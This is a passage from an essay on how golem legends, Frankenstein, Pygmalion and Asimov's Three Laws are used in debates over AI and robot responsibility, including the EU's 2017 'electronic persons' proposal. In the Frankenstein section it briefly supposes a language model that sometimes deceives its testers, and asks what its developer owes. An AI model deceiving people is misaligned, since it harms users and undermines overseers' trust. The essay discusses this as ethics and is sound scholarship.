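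### Rosenberg's protector

In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi, published a book about Loew's wonders that he claimed to have taken from a manuscript by Loew's son-in-law. In Rosenberg's story, Loew makes the golem in 1580 to protect Jews from the blood libel, the false accusation that they murdered Christians for ritual purposes, and unmakes it in 1590. Before Rosenberg, according to the National Endowment for the Humanities, the Prague golem did household tasks. The Jewish Museum Berlin notes that the golem was well suited to being a protector because it was strong, obeyed only the rabbi and couldn't be killed by violence.

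The book is a forgery. Leiman points out that in it Loew debates a cardinal who never existed and meets Emperor Rudolph II three years before Rudolph became emperor. The manuscript supposedly came from the Royal Library in Metz, which never existed either. In 1913 Rosenberg published another story about Loew from the same imaginary library. In a reprint of his study, Leiman (2004) shows that Rosenberg took almost the whole plot from Arthur Conan Doyle.

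Very little goes wrong with Rosenberg's golem, and the wrongdoers in the story are the people who accuse the Jews. Rubin finds only a hint that the golem might escape control. The setting is odd for a story about such accusations, because Rudolph's reign was a fairly tolerant time for Prague's Jews. The Forward's *A Lost Original Springs Up Anew* offers a likelier background, a blood-libel case near Prague about a decade before Rosenberg's book appeared. His golem is therefore much better evidence about what frightened Jews around 1900 than about either Prague in 1580 or machines.

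Paul Wegener's 1920 film *The Golem: How He Came into the World* and H. Leivick's 1921 play *The Golem* made the creature destructive again. Rubin says writers on science and technology mostly use these later versions.

Anyone who cites "the golem runs amok" as ancient wisdom about machines therefore has the date wrong. The golem became dangerous in the seventeenth century, and its Prague rampage first appeared in print sixteen years after *Frankenstein*. The error matters because people cite the story's age as a reason to trust it. If rabbis had warned of rebellious servants 1,500 years ago, they could not have got the idea from factories or horror novels. Wegener and Leivick could have got it from either, so their golems add very little evidence beyond the other robot stories of their time.

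### Gadamer and the possibility of a wrong reading

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's account of interpretation helps explain this error. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argued that people always interpret a text from within a tradition of earlier readings, which shapes many of their expectations about it. He called these expectations prejudices, in the old sense of judgements made in advance, and he called the continuing influence of earlier readings "effective history". Nobody can read without such expectations, and he thought nobody should want to, because a reader who expected nothing could not begin. A good reader guesses what the text means, notices where the guess doesn't fit, and revises it.

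Modern presentations of the golem show how this happens. Sefaria's *Robot* page gives the Talmud passage in a translation where Rava creates "a man, a golem, using forces of sanctity". Everything after "a man" is absent from the Aramaic. A bookseller advertising a first edition of *Der jüdische Gil Blas* writes that Loew made his golem to defend Jews against persecution and the blood libel, but neither appears in Kohn's footnote, which is translated on the same page. The bookseller seems to have read the 1834 novel with Rosenberg's version in mind.

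The American critic E. D. Hirsch objected in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) that Gadamer leaves no room for wrong readings. If everyone reads from within a tradition, the bookseller has just read from within a later one. Hirsch argued that nobody can say one interpretation is more correct than another unless the text has a fixed meaning, which he identified with what the author meant. He thought that later readers may find new significance in a text, but that its meaning stays the same.

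Gadamer can reply that his good reader must give up an expectation when the text contradicts it. Nothing in the Talmud supports a reading in which Rava's man threatens anyone. Arnold's letter rules out the idea that Elias's golem disobeyed, and Kohn's footnote shows that the bookseller is wrong. These readings fail even if everyone in the reader's community accepts them. The Talmud passage is too short to settle whether Zeira is blaming Rava. Hirsch would look for the author's intention, but that method is hard to apply to a legend that dozens of people retold for different purposes.

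The reply works if someone checks. Gadamer's account is weak because a community can pass on the same mistake for generations without any reader noticing a conflict, especially if few people see the older texts. Scholars corrected the date of the Prague golem by looking through old books, not through philosophy.

Even learned readers' use of sources needs checking. Byron Sherwin, a rabbi who applied the legend to biotechnology in *Golems Among Us* (2004), supports human creativity with a Talmudic line about becoming God's partner in creation. Rubin looked up the line and found that it says a judge who gives a completely true judgement is treated as if he were God's partner. It has no obvious connection with technology. Rubin accepts that Sherwin may read the early golems in the light of the modern ones, but objects that the result is not typical of about 1,500 years of Jewish thought. Sherwin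 can still defend genetic research, but he needs a better reason than this line.

### Scholem and the computer at Rehovot

On 17 June 1965 the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, dedicated a new computer. Scholem had suggested naming it Golem Aleph, or Golem Number One, and Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, agreed provided that Scholem came and explained the name. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* describes the speech. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* also has a golem in its title, but hardly discusses it.

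Scholem compared the 22 Hebrew letters that brought Loew's golem to life with the two digits the computer used, and joked that the old kabbalists would have welcomed the simplification. Both creations also needed energy, which the golem got from the name of God and the computer from electricity. Scholem saw differences as well. The golem looked like a man and grew, while the computer was not beautiful and computers would shrink. He doubted that the golem could correct its mistakes, but the computer seemed able to learn. He ended with a request to the computer: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

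Scholem was partly joking, and he complained that the institute had never funded his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic. But he was more careful than many people who compare golems with machines, because he included the differences. The best similarity he found is that both depend on arranging symbols, which doesn't show that they will fail in the same way. Loew's golem ran wild because Loew forgot a religious duty on the eve of the Sabbath, and Scholem didn't claim that anything similar could happen to a computer. By Bartha's standard for analogies, he would have needed such a connection to turn his closing joke into a warning.

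The Atlanta Jewish Times article *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?* praises Scholem's foresight and treats a golem that follows orders without common sense as an example of the alignment problem. It also asks whether people will be able to turn AI off in time, as Loew did with his golem. This works as an explanation of the problem, but choosing Loew makes the solution look easier than choosing Elias would, since Elias's golem killed him when he turned it off.

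### Can a golem complete a prayer quorum?

Rabbis have also used the legend to reason about what an artificial man is. In the early eighteenth century Tzvi Ashkenazi, Emden's father and a descendant of Elias of Chełm, wrote a responsum (a rabbi's answer to a legal question) about golems. In it he asked whether a golem could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten men that Jewish law requires for certain prayers.

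Ashkenazi first considers a reason to count such a man in a quorum. According to the Talmud, someone who raises an orphan is regarded as the child's parent, and tradition calls the deeds of the righteous their offspring. A man made by a righteous Jew might therefore count as a Jew's child. Against this, Ashkenazi cites Zeira's destruction of the man Rava made. He reasons that if the man could have completed a quorum, he would have had a use, and Zeira would not have destroyed him.

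Ashkenazi says that Zeira didn't commit murder, because he reads the biblical ban on shedding human blood (Genesis 9:6) as applying only to a person formed inside another person, which Rava's man was not. Zeira was therefore free to destroy the man if he had no use, and his doing so suggests that a golem can't count toward a quorum. Emden later compared the golem with people whom the law excuses from religious duties because they lack understanding, and concluded that it was more like an animal in human form.

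This argument is specific enough for a reader to dispute particular steps. For example, Zeira may already have had ten men, or may never have thought about the quorum. A journalist's claim that AI is a golem is rarely specific enough to dispute in this way.

Recent Jewish writers have started to apply this material to AI. One of Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence* source sheets puts Rava's man beside later golem texts. The Jewish Link (2025) jokes that Rava's man didn't answer because Rava hadn't given him a large language model. But a chatbot really would pass the test that Rava's man failed, so if he was excluded because he was silent, the precedent no longer applies. Under Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis, the machine's fluency makes no difference, because nobody gave birth to it. If understanding is what matters, as Emden's comparison suggests, someone first has to find out whether the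 machine understands anything, and no one can learn that from the Talmud.

In a 2019 responsum for the Conservative movement's law committee, the American rabbi Daniel Nevins asked whether a robot could perform a religious commandment, and whether Jewish law could treat it as a person or even as a Jew. He did not find that existing machines qualified. An article in The Jerusalem Post is too generous in claiming that rabbinic literature worked through AI's many ethical questions centuries ago. Ashkenazi worked out what would follow if birth, or usefulness, were what mattered, but he did not address who pays when a self-driving car hits someone.

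A story can be put to more use in a legal tradition than in a casual citation because the tradition has rules for drawing conclusions. Ashkenazi has to identify the passage he relies on and address the passages that count against his conclusion. Other rabbis can then reject his inference, and a later rabbi who wants to apply the ruling to a chatbot has to show that the chatbot resembles the golem in the respect that decided the case. Someone who mentions the golem in a speech about AI can choose any version of the story and draw any moral from it, and nobody has to respond.

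These rules also limit who has reason to accept the result. Ashkenazi could get a ruling from a few words of Aramaic because he and his readers believed that Zeira would have acted rightly. Someone who doesn't share that belief has no reason to accept his conclusion about the quorum. Even for someone who does, the conclusion concerns only what the law requires and is not evidence of what goes on inside a machine.

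## Frankenstein: one novel, opposite lessons

On 16 February 2017 the members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on who should pay when a robot causes harm. Their request, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with Frankenstein's monster, followed by Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robot. (Pygmalion is a sculptor in Ovid who falls in love with his ivory statue of a woman, which the goddess Venus brings to life.)

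The stories appear in a recital, one of the reasons given before the demands in this kind of document. The members use it to claim that people have long "fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines", usually in human form. Four old stories reasonably support a claim about what people have imagined, although none of the four beings is a machine in the ordinary sense. Victor Frankenstein works with pieces of dead bodies, Pygmalion with ivory, the rabbi with clay, and Čapek's factory with an artificial living substance. The members also credit Čapek with coining the word "robot", but he said his brother Josef had suggested it.

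Apart from a remark about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the members don't mention fiction again. They draw no lesson from the four stories, and it would be hard to find one that fits them all, since Pygmalion marries his statue and lives happily. Deleting the recital would not change any of the proposals or the arguments for them.

### Electronic persons

The legal argument concerns robots that learn. Under the EU rules of the time, people seeking compensation from a manufacturer had to prove that its product was defective and that the defect had injured them. The members worried that a robot might learn to do something harmful that nobody could trace to a defect or a particular person's mistake. They suggested a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance like that for cars, and a fund for victims whom the insurance didn't cover. Under a model licence in the annex, designers should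 include "kill switches".

They also listed six legal options for the Commission to study, the last of which was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The law already treats a company as a person in a limited sense, so that it can own money and people can sue it, and an electronic person would presumably work similarly. Elsewhere in the resolution the members are more cautious, writing that for now the responsibility must lie with a human, and that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be.

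In 2018 more than 150 experts called the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" in an open letter to the Commission (Euronews, 2018). They thought Parliament had "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. The article explained that the new status would shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. The letter, written by the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans, also objected to relying on science fiction (RENFORCE Blog, 2018).

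That last complaint is hard to confirm from the resolution, which bases its case for electronic persons on liability law. But the members defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support", so a chatbot would have fallen outside their rules. Stories about androids may have encouraged them to picture AI with a body, though a committee writing about robots could easily have done so without them.

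The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In an early reply to Parliament, it said that EU laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. In October 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on defective products, which will cover software as well as physical goods from December 2026, keeps responsibility with manufacturers and other businesses.

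Readers of *Frankenstein* also disagree about whether a maker should answer for what its creation does, and the members could have found passages in the novel to support more than one answer.

### Making the creature or leaving it

In Mary Shelley's novel, published anonymously in 1818, Victor Frankenstein is a student at Ingolstadt who discovers how to give life to dead matter. He builds a huge man and runs away in disgust as soon as the creature opens his eyes. The creature teaches himself to speak and read, but almost everyone who sees him attacks him or flees. He murders Victor's little brother, then asks Victor to make him a female companion and promises to live with her in the wilds of South America. Victor agrees, but changes his mind and tears the unfinished woman apart. The creature then kills Victor's best friend and, later, Victor's bride. Victor chases him to the Arctic, tells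 the story to an explorer called Robert Walton, and dies.

Readers who think Victor's fault was making the creature can quote Victor himself. He tells Walton to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". He admits to torturing live animals for his research, and he decides that any study that weakens a person's affections is "certainly unlawful". The best support for this reading is the scene where he destroys the second creature, because this time he thinks about the consequences before he finishes the work. He worries that the pair might have children who would endanger the whole human race. He also realises the new creature will be able to reason for herself and may refuse to keep "a compact made before her creation".

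The case for the other reading begins on the night the creature comes to life. He lifts the curtain of Victor's bed and stretches out a hand, and Victor escapes downstairs. When Victor comes back the next day and finds the apartment empty, he claps his hands for joy. He doesn't ask where the creature, confused and eight feet tall, has gone or whom he might meet. Later, on a glacier in the Alps, the creature tells Victor "I ought to be thy Adam" and says misery made him a fiend. Victor admits that he then felt for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were".

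The French sociologist Bruno Latour (2012), in *Love Your Monsters*, bases an argument about environmental politics on this second reading. Victor's crime, he writes, was abandoning the creature, and modern societies do the same when they blame their technologies for harm that comes from failing to look after them. He compares this to giving up on a child's education. Latour wants people to intervene more, since even a French national park needs constant work to stay natural enough for tourists. The precautionary principle allows governments to act against a danger before scientists are certain of it. Latour interprets it as a duty to follow the consequences of an action all the way through, though many people treat it as a reason not to do new things.

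The American political theorist Langdon Winner called the last chapter of his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology* "Frankenstein's Problem", and he applied the idea to AI in an essay for the website Resilience, *Frankenstein* (2017). He thinks people pursue power through technology first and recognise their responsibilities later, if ever. This is close to Latour's view of what Victor did wrong, but Winner disagrees with him about whether to go on inventing. He complains that hardly any of the experts who warn about AI propose to stop developing it, and he compares an open letter recommending more research to a call for proposals that Victor might have sent to his colleagues. In March 2023, however, thousands of people did sign a call for a six-month pause.

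The Australian writer Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, answers Latour by rewriting the plot. In his version, Victor is only an anxious assistant. The real maker is his chemistry professor, Waldman, who loves the power the monster gives him and has more monsters cloned. Hamilton calls for a pause and wants someone wiser to replace Waldman. His version fits a company that profits from AI much better than Shelley's novel does, because in the novel nobody funds Victor and he has nothing to sell. But it supports a conclusion about corporate power only because Hamilton added that power to the story.

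### What Shelley changed in 1831

Shelley's revised edition of 1831 gives more support to readers who blame Victor for making the creature. In its new introduction, she calls "any human endeavour to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator" supremely frightful, and claims to have altered little except the style. *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831* (Edward James, 2018) reprints the introduction and lists the major changes.

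In *Revising Frankenstein*, the literary scholar Anne Mellor (1988) calls this claim a "defensive lie". She argues that in the 1818 edition, Victor is free to abandon his research or to care for the creature. By the 1831 edition, Shelley had lost two more children and her husband, and she repeatedly added references to fate. Victor now says destiny had decreed his "utter and terrible destruction". Mellor concludes that his only remaining error is deciding to build a man.

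Victor may talk about fate because it excuses him. Mellor considers this and replies that two of the women now talk the same way. Her examples are fairly thin. Elizabeth, Victor's fiancée, writes about the lake, the mountains and her contented home. Justine, a servant whom a court has condemned for the creature's first murder, resigns herself to the will of Heaven. Neither woman has to share Victor's opinion of his own guilt to talk this way.

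Shelley also added a passage in 1831 that makes the abandonment look worse. Victor remembers that his parents were deeply conscious of "what they owed towards the being to which they had given life". Mellor notices the contrast with how he treats the creature. The revision therefore changes the balance between the readings without removing either, and anyone who quotes the novel for a moral should mention the edition. There is also an 1823 edition, which Shelley's father arranged while she was in Italy. Charles Robinson (1996), in *Introduction to The Frankenstein Notebooks*, counts at least 120 changed words in it.

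### What each reading asks of a developer

Suppose a company trains a language model and its testers find that the model sometimes deceives people. If Victor's fault was making the creature, the company was wrong to train the model and should delete it and not train a more capable one. If his fault was leaving the creature, the company should keep people working on the model, find out why it deceives, monitor it after release and pay for any harm. A company that quietly moved its staff to the next product would be doing what Victor did when he found his apartment empty.

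The second reading can also require restraint. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and the company can't withdraw the copies. A developer that takes the duty of care seriously might refuse to publish them for that reason, or refuse to build something it doesn't know how to look after. The same reading counts against electronic personhood, at least if the new status would let the maker escape responsibility.

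It is less clear to whom the developer would owe this care. Victor wrongs both the creature and the people it kills. The creature plainly suffers and describes its suffering at length, but people disagree about whether a language model can suffer. If it can't, the developer owes care only to the people the model might harm, and Latour's advice to love the monster is misleading.

A popular version of Latour's lesson also fits the novel badly. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein turns 200 can we control our modern monsters* sets Latour against Elon Musk's fear of AI, and explains that Victor should have educated his "child" so that it could learn how to behave. But the creature does get a moral education. He reads Plutarch and *Paradise Lost*, spends months observing a kind family, and knows that murder is wrong when he commits it. He lacks company, and in the novel his loneliness leads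 to violence. Bartha's test for analogies requires a causal connection that could hold in both cases, and nobody has shown that language models deceive people because they are lonely. The analogy does better if the connection is that nobody was in a position to stop the creature because Victor made no effort to find out where he was.

### How far the text can decide

Some readings are wrong. Winner points out that in the 1931 film the creature has a defective brain and can't speak, so a viewer could conclude that the problem was bad parts. Shelley's creature is articulate, and his first acts towards other people are kind. He secretly gathers firewood for a poor family. Later he saves a girl from drowning, and her companion shoots him.

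Readers can't tell from the novel whether Victor's worse fault was making the creature or leaving him, because he does both. No one in the novel makes a creature and then looks after it, so readers never see whether care would have worked. The creature insists that it would have, but he says so while bargaining for a companion. Victor comes to think that the creature is simply malicious, but that belief reduces his own blame. Readers get the creature's speeches on the glacier only through Victor, who repeats them to Walton and then corrects Walton's notes and livens up the conversations.

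Victor is undecided as he dies. He accepts that he had a duty to make the creature happy, but he thinks his duty to other human beings was greater. He advises Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, and then adds that another man may succeed where he failed. Hirsch held that a text means what its author intended, so on his account the novel's meaning would depend on which view Shelley held. If Mellor is right, she held different views in 1818 and in 1831.

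To find out whether care would have worked, someone would need to make several creatures and raise half of them kindly. Shelley invented the life of only one. A reader who is sure that love would have saved the creature got that conviction from outside the novel, probably from experience of children.

### Whether novels give moral knowledge

If one novel can teach opposite lessons, that seems to undermine the idea that literature teaches people how to act. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum has an answer, because she doesn't think novels teach by supplying rules. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she argues that acting well depends on noticing what matters in a particular situation, and that long, detailed novels give readers practice at this. One of her main examples is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, in which a father and his married daughter have to part without hurting each other.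 "A father should let his daughter go" leaves out most of what he does well, which is in how he sees her and what he leaves unsaid.

Nussbaum's argument suggests a more modest use for *Frankenstein*. A first-time reader can easily share Victor's delight at finding the apartment empty, because he has been terrified, but will find the scene uncomfortable after learning what the creature was going through that night. An engineer who remembered that discomfort might be quicker to notice her own relief when a troublesome product became another team's problem. This would be useful whether or not she thought the product should exist.

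The British Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a difficulty for this kind of view in "The Power of Example" (1986). A novelist has already picked out the features of a situation that matter, whereas in life people have to work out for themselves what sort of situation they are in, which is often the hard part. Parliament's dispute with the 150 experts was largely about a question of this sort. Both sides presumably thought that somebody should compensate an injured person, but they disagreed about whether a robot that learns is more like a company or a faulty appliance.

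Shelley withstands this objection better than many novelists would, because her characters describe the creature in incompatible ways. Victor calls him a demon. A blind old man takes him for a polite stranger in trouble, until the old man's son comes in and sees him. But Shelley's readers can be confident that the creature thinks and feels. Developers would most need to find out whether a language model does too, and they have no author to tell them.

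In "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992), the American philosopher Jerome Stolnitz asks what truths readers can take away from literature. He reduces *Pride and Prejudice* to the claim that pride and prejudice keep attractive people apart, which nobody needs a novel to learn. Putting Elizabeth Bennet and Mr Darcy back in makes the claim more specific, but then it is no longer about real people. *Frankenstein* seems to have the same problem. "Take responsibility for what you make" is true, and no AI company would deny it. Parliament's sentence about a trainer's responsibility growing with the length of the training is much drier but more informative for a developer, because someone could disagree with it.

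Nussbaum can reply to Stolnitz that novels teach a skill, and that a lesson can teach a skill even when its summary is trivial. "Move your arms and legs" is a trivial summary of a swimming lesson, but people still learn to swim. Her reply is fair if novels do teach a skill, but that depends on what happens to readers, which philosophers can't find out by rereading the novels. The philosopher Gregory Currie asked for evidence in "Does Great Literature Make Us Better?", a 2013 essay for The New York Times, and again in *Imagining and Knowing* (2020). He was struck by how strongly people believe in the benefits of literature when so few have tested them. Finding that keen readers are perceptive wouldn't be enough, since perceptive people may enjoy novels more.

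### Testing readers

A few months after Currie's essay, the psychologists David Comer Kidd and Emanuele Castano published "Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind" in *Science*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In the first of five experiments, 86 people read either a literary short story by a writer such as Chekhov or Don DeLillo, or a magazine article on a subject such as the history of the potato. They then looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words best described each expression. The fiction readers got about 26 right on average, and the others about 23.5.

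This is the experiment that Dillon reported had failed to replicate. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues (2016) combined results from 792 participants across several laboratories and found no advantage from reading a literary passage. Kidd and Castano objected that some of these participants hadn't properly read the texts. In 2018 a project led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, generally with much bigger samples. Thirteen replicated, but Kidd and Castano's did not.

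The wider evidence is slightly more favorable to fiction. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir (2018) pooled 14 experiments and found that reading fiction improved people's understanding of others by about 0.15 standard deviations. If that estimate is right, a randomly chosen person who had just read fiction would outscore one who hadn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

None of this refutes Nussbaum, whose claim is about years of careful reading. Panero's group did find that people who had read more fiction over their lives scored higher, but this is only a correlation, like the one Dillon found. Even a large effect would leave most of her claim untested, because someone can recognise an emotion in a photograph, a skill as useful to a confidence trickster as to a nurse, without knowing what they owe the person.

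### *Artificial Humanities*

Nina Beguš, a researcher at Berkeley, defends the use of literary methods in AI in *Artificial Humanities* (2025). She wants literary scholars to contribute during the technology's development, and she examines fictional artificial beings alongside real ones. Pygmalion matters more to her than Frankenstein. In George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, a phonetics professor teaches the flower seller Eliza Doolittle to pass for a duchess. Joseph Weizenbaum named his 1960s chatbot ELIZA after her, and Beguš traces the connection forward to today's language models. She is also interested in the origins of the human-like design of virtual assistants and social robots, including their gender.

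Stolnitz's objection has little force here, because the claim that a tradition of stories encouraged engineers to aim for human-like conversation is specific and could be false. Weizenbaum explained his choice of name, so the link to Shaw is secure in his case. For later systems, a rival explanation is that a model trained on human writing will sound human whatever its makers have read.

O'Neill's objection is more serious, although comparing many stories helps with it. A developer who has thought about statues, pupils and monsters can try several descriptions of a chatbot, and may be slower to assume the first is correct. After Shaw's professor wins his bet, Eliza asks what is to become of her, which he has never considered. Whether anyone should ask that question on behalf of a chatbot depends on what chatbots are like, and Shaw's play isn't evidence about that.

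Currie's demand for evidence applies to much of this field. Maria Ioana Oancea (2025), in *Frankenstein or Pygmalion*, compares two of the stories that Parliament listed. Pygmalion leaves the giving of life to Venus, which spares him any guilt, while Victor acts alone. Oancea hypothesizes that people see AI as a threat only when it challenges the definition of being human. She supports this with novels, literary theory and chatbots' answers to her questions, but it is a claim about the public, and a survey could test it. It is also probably too strong, because an office worker can fear losing her job to a computer without wondering what it means to be human.

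In "Experimental Narratives" (2024), Beguš compared 250 stories by people she had recruited online with 80 by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all written in response to prompts about a human who creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. The models' stories were more progressive about gender and sexuality than the human ones, but less imaginative. This is good evidence about how people and models retell a myth, but it doesn't show that engineers who study the myth will build better chatbots, which a company would want to know before hiring a literary scholar. To find out, a researcher could give some design teams a course based on Beguš's readings and others an equally long course without fiction, then have judges compare the teams' chatbots without knowing which course each team took.

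## Asimov's Three Laws and robot rules drawn from science fiction

When the American writer Isaac Asimov began publishing robot stories around 1940, robots in fiction usually destroyed the people who made them. He was tired of that plot, and thought that if knowledge was dangerous, people should use more knowledge to make it safer. His own robots would have safeguards, like other tools. He credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with putting the safeguards into words, and Campbell credited him:

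1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Many of Asimov's stories are about the Three Laws going wrong. Even so, people hearing for the first time about research on how machines should behave often reply that Asimov has already solved the problem.

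### How Speedy gets stuck

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) was the first story to include all three laws together. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are restarting a mining station on Mercury and will die if they can't get more selenium. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy doesn't come back, and they find him running in a huge circle around the pool, quoting Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

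In Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", Donovan sends the robot Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool, but something near the pool could destroy him. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, pushes Speedy towards the pool only weakly. The Third Law, which requires him to protect himself, pushes him away more strongly than usual because his makers strengthened it in such an expensive robot. Speedy circles the pool at the distance where the two pushes are equal.

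Suppose the order pushes Speedy towards the pool with a strength of 5 at every distance, while self-preservation pushes him back with a strength of 10 at the edge of the pool, falling steadily to zero at 100 metres. At d metres, the push back is 10 × (1 − d/100), which equals 5 when d is 50. If he goes closer, self-preservation turns him round, and if he goes further away, the order does. An ordinary robot with a push back of only 4 at the edge would walk straight to the pool, and Speedy would too if Donovan had given him an order with a strength of 12. The engineers try putting acid in his path, but this only changes where he circles. In the example, doubling the danger moves him from 50 metres to 75.

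Powell finally risks his life by walking out into the heat. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy comes to save him.

As written, the laws produce no deadlock, because the Third Law gives way whenever it conflicts with the Second. Speedy should have gone to the pool, whatever it did to him. He gets stuck because his makers turned the ranking into a set of strengths and then strengthened the Third Law to protect their investment. Nobody could predict this from the text of the laws, which are much better known than the story, according to a Robohub article. Retellings can also get the conflict wrong. Vanderbilt University Libraries' exhibition page *Runaround* describes it as one between preserving human life and preserving Speedy. If those two laws could deadlock, Powell might have died when he put himself in danger to free Speedy.

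### Stories as test cases

In "Little Lost Robot", people work briefly near radiation that is harmless to them at that dose but ruins robots' brains. The robots keep destroying themselves by rushing in to save people who are in no danger, so the company makes some robots whose First Law only forbids them to harm a human being. But one of these robots could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. In Asimov's later novels, robots adopt a further law that puts humanity above any individual, but one robot admits that in practice they could never decide what would injure humanity.

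These stories can count against a rule, even though stories of robot revolt are very weak evidence for a forecast. The claim that the Three Laws would keep people safe covers every situation, so one possible situation in which they fail refutes it. Asimov can have made the situation up, as long as it is possible. The falling weight meets this condition because it requires only a robot that follows the shortened law as written. Speedy's circling depends on how Asimov's imaginary robot brains combine the laws, so it counts only against machines built in a similar way.

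When the laws work in a story, they work because Asimov wanted them to, so an engineer can't infer that they would work in a real robot. The stories also don't show how often a real robot would meet the situations they describe.

Asimov compared the laws to the principles behind any good tool, which should be safe, do its job and last. He also wrote that they were the only way for rational people to deal with robots, although he added sadly that people are not always rational. These remarks make it hard to conclude that he meant the laws simply as a warning against rules.

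### What the laws do to the robot

In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson objects to the laws partly on the robot's behalf. Her main example is Andrew, the household robot in Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man". Andrew earns money carving wood and persuades a judge to grant him his freedom, but he still has to follow the Three Laws. When bullies order him to undress and then to take himself apart, the Second Law makes him obey. He can't defend himself because he might injure one of them, which would break the First Law. A member of his owner's family arrives in time to save him.

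Anderson argues that Andrew meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for moral standing, which a being has when its interests count for its own sake. Jeremy Bentham thought the important question was whether a being can suffer, and Andrew seems able to. Kant required self-consciousness, which Andrew has. Michael Tooley held that nobody can have a right to something without being able to want it, and Andrew wants to be free. If he has moral standing, it is wrong to make him a slave, as the Three Laws do.

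This is a good argument about any machine like Andrew. Asimov could make Andrew suffer by writing that he did, but Anderson accepts that it would be very hard to establish that a real robot suffers. A sceptic could always reply that somebody had programmed it to talk that way.

Anderson's other argument doesn't require the robot to have moral standing. Kant believed animals lack it, but people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. Anderson thinks the same would apply to robots that resemble us, so the Three Laws shouldn't let people mistreat them. She points out that the bullies go on to insult the man who rescues Andrew. But Asimov invented the bullies, and they may be rude to everyone. Whether abusing robots makes people crueller is a question for psychologists. If it does, a government could punish the abuse without changing the robots' rules.

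Anderson prefers W. D. Ross's theory to fixed laws. In his theory, people have several duties, and a stronger duty can override a weaker one. She admits that Ross offers no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties, which is roughly Speedy's problem, but hopes that a machine could learn one from experts' judgements about particular cases. She would start with machines that only advise people, because people could use an adviser without first settling its moral standing. She again rejected the laws as a basis for machine ethics in her 2011 chapter, *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*.

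### Rules for the people who build robots

In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, argued that Asimov's Three Laws wrongly make robots responsible for safety. When a real robot hurts someone, the law treats it as a product, and people look for whoever built it, instructed it or failed to stop it. Some of their other objections are now out of date. For example, they wrote that machines couldn't follow an open-ended conversation, which language models now do easily.

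They proposed three replacements. Nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. In practice this would include fitting recorders like an aircraft's black box and making sure a robot behaves sensibly when it loses its radio signal. A robot must also respond to people in a way that suits their roles, so it might ignore a hacker. Under this rule, Andrew could have ignored the bullies. Finally, a robot should be able to protect itself as long as it can hand over control smoothly. Speedy fails this requirement because he ignores an order to return, and Powell has to risk death to get him back.

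A British group went further in September 2010, at a retreat organised by two research councils. Its members came from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, formally published the five principles they wrote there, which had been online since 2011. They call Asimov's laws "fictional devices" and ask how a robot could possibly know every way in which a human being might come to harm. Their main objection is that laws should apply to the people who design and use robots. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explains that the group intended its first three principles as corrections of Asimov's laws. (EPSRC is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council.)

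| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods | UK principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Robots may not injure people or let them come to harm | People may not deploy a robot without meeting the highest standards of safety and ethics | People should not design robots mainly as weapons, except for national security |
| Second | Robots must obey orders | Robots must respond to people as suits their roles | People are responsible for robots, and should make them comply with the law, including on privacy |
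| Third | Robots must protect themselves | Robots must be able to protect themselves, and to hand over control smoothly | Robots are products, and designers should make them safe and secure |

The remaining two principles are that nobody should use the illusion of a robot's feelings to exploit vulnerable people, and that it should always be possible to find out who is responsible for a robot, as it is for a car. This rules out the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament suggested in 2017.

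The principles were partly a compromise. Bryson writes that most people at the retreat had pacifist wishes, but robots were already weapons of war, and the group thought that opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would reduce its influence. The group did delete a phrase that would have let manufacturers and owners give robots the means to defend themselves. The research council worried that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food.

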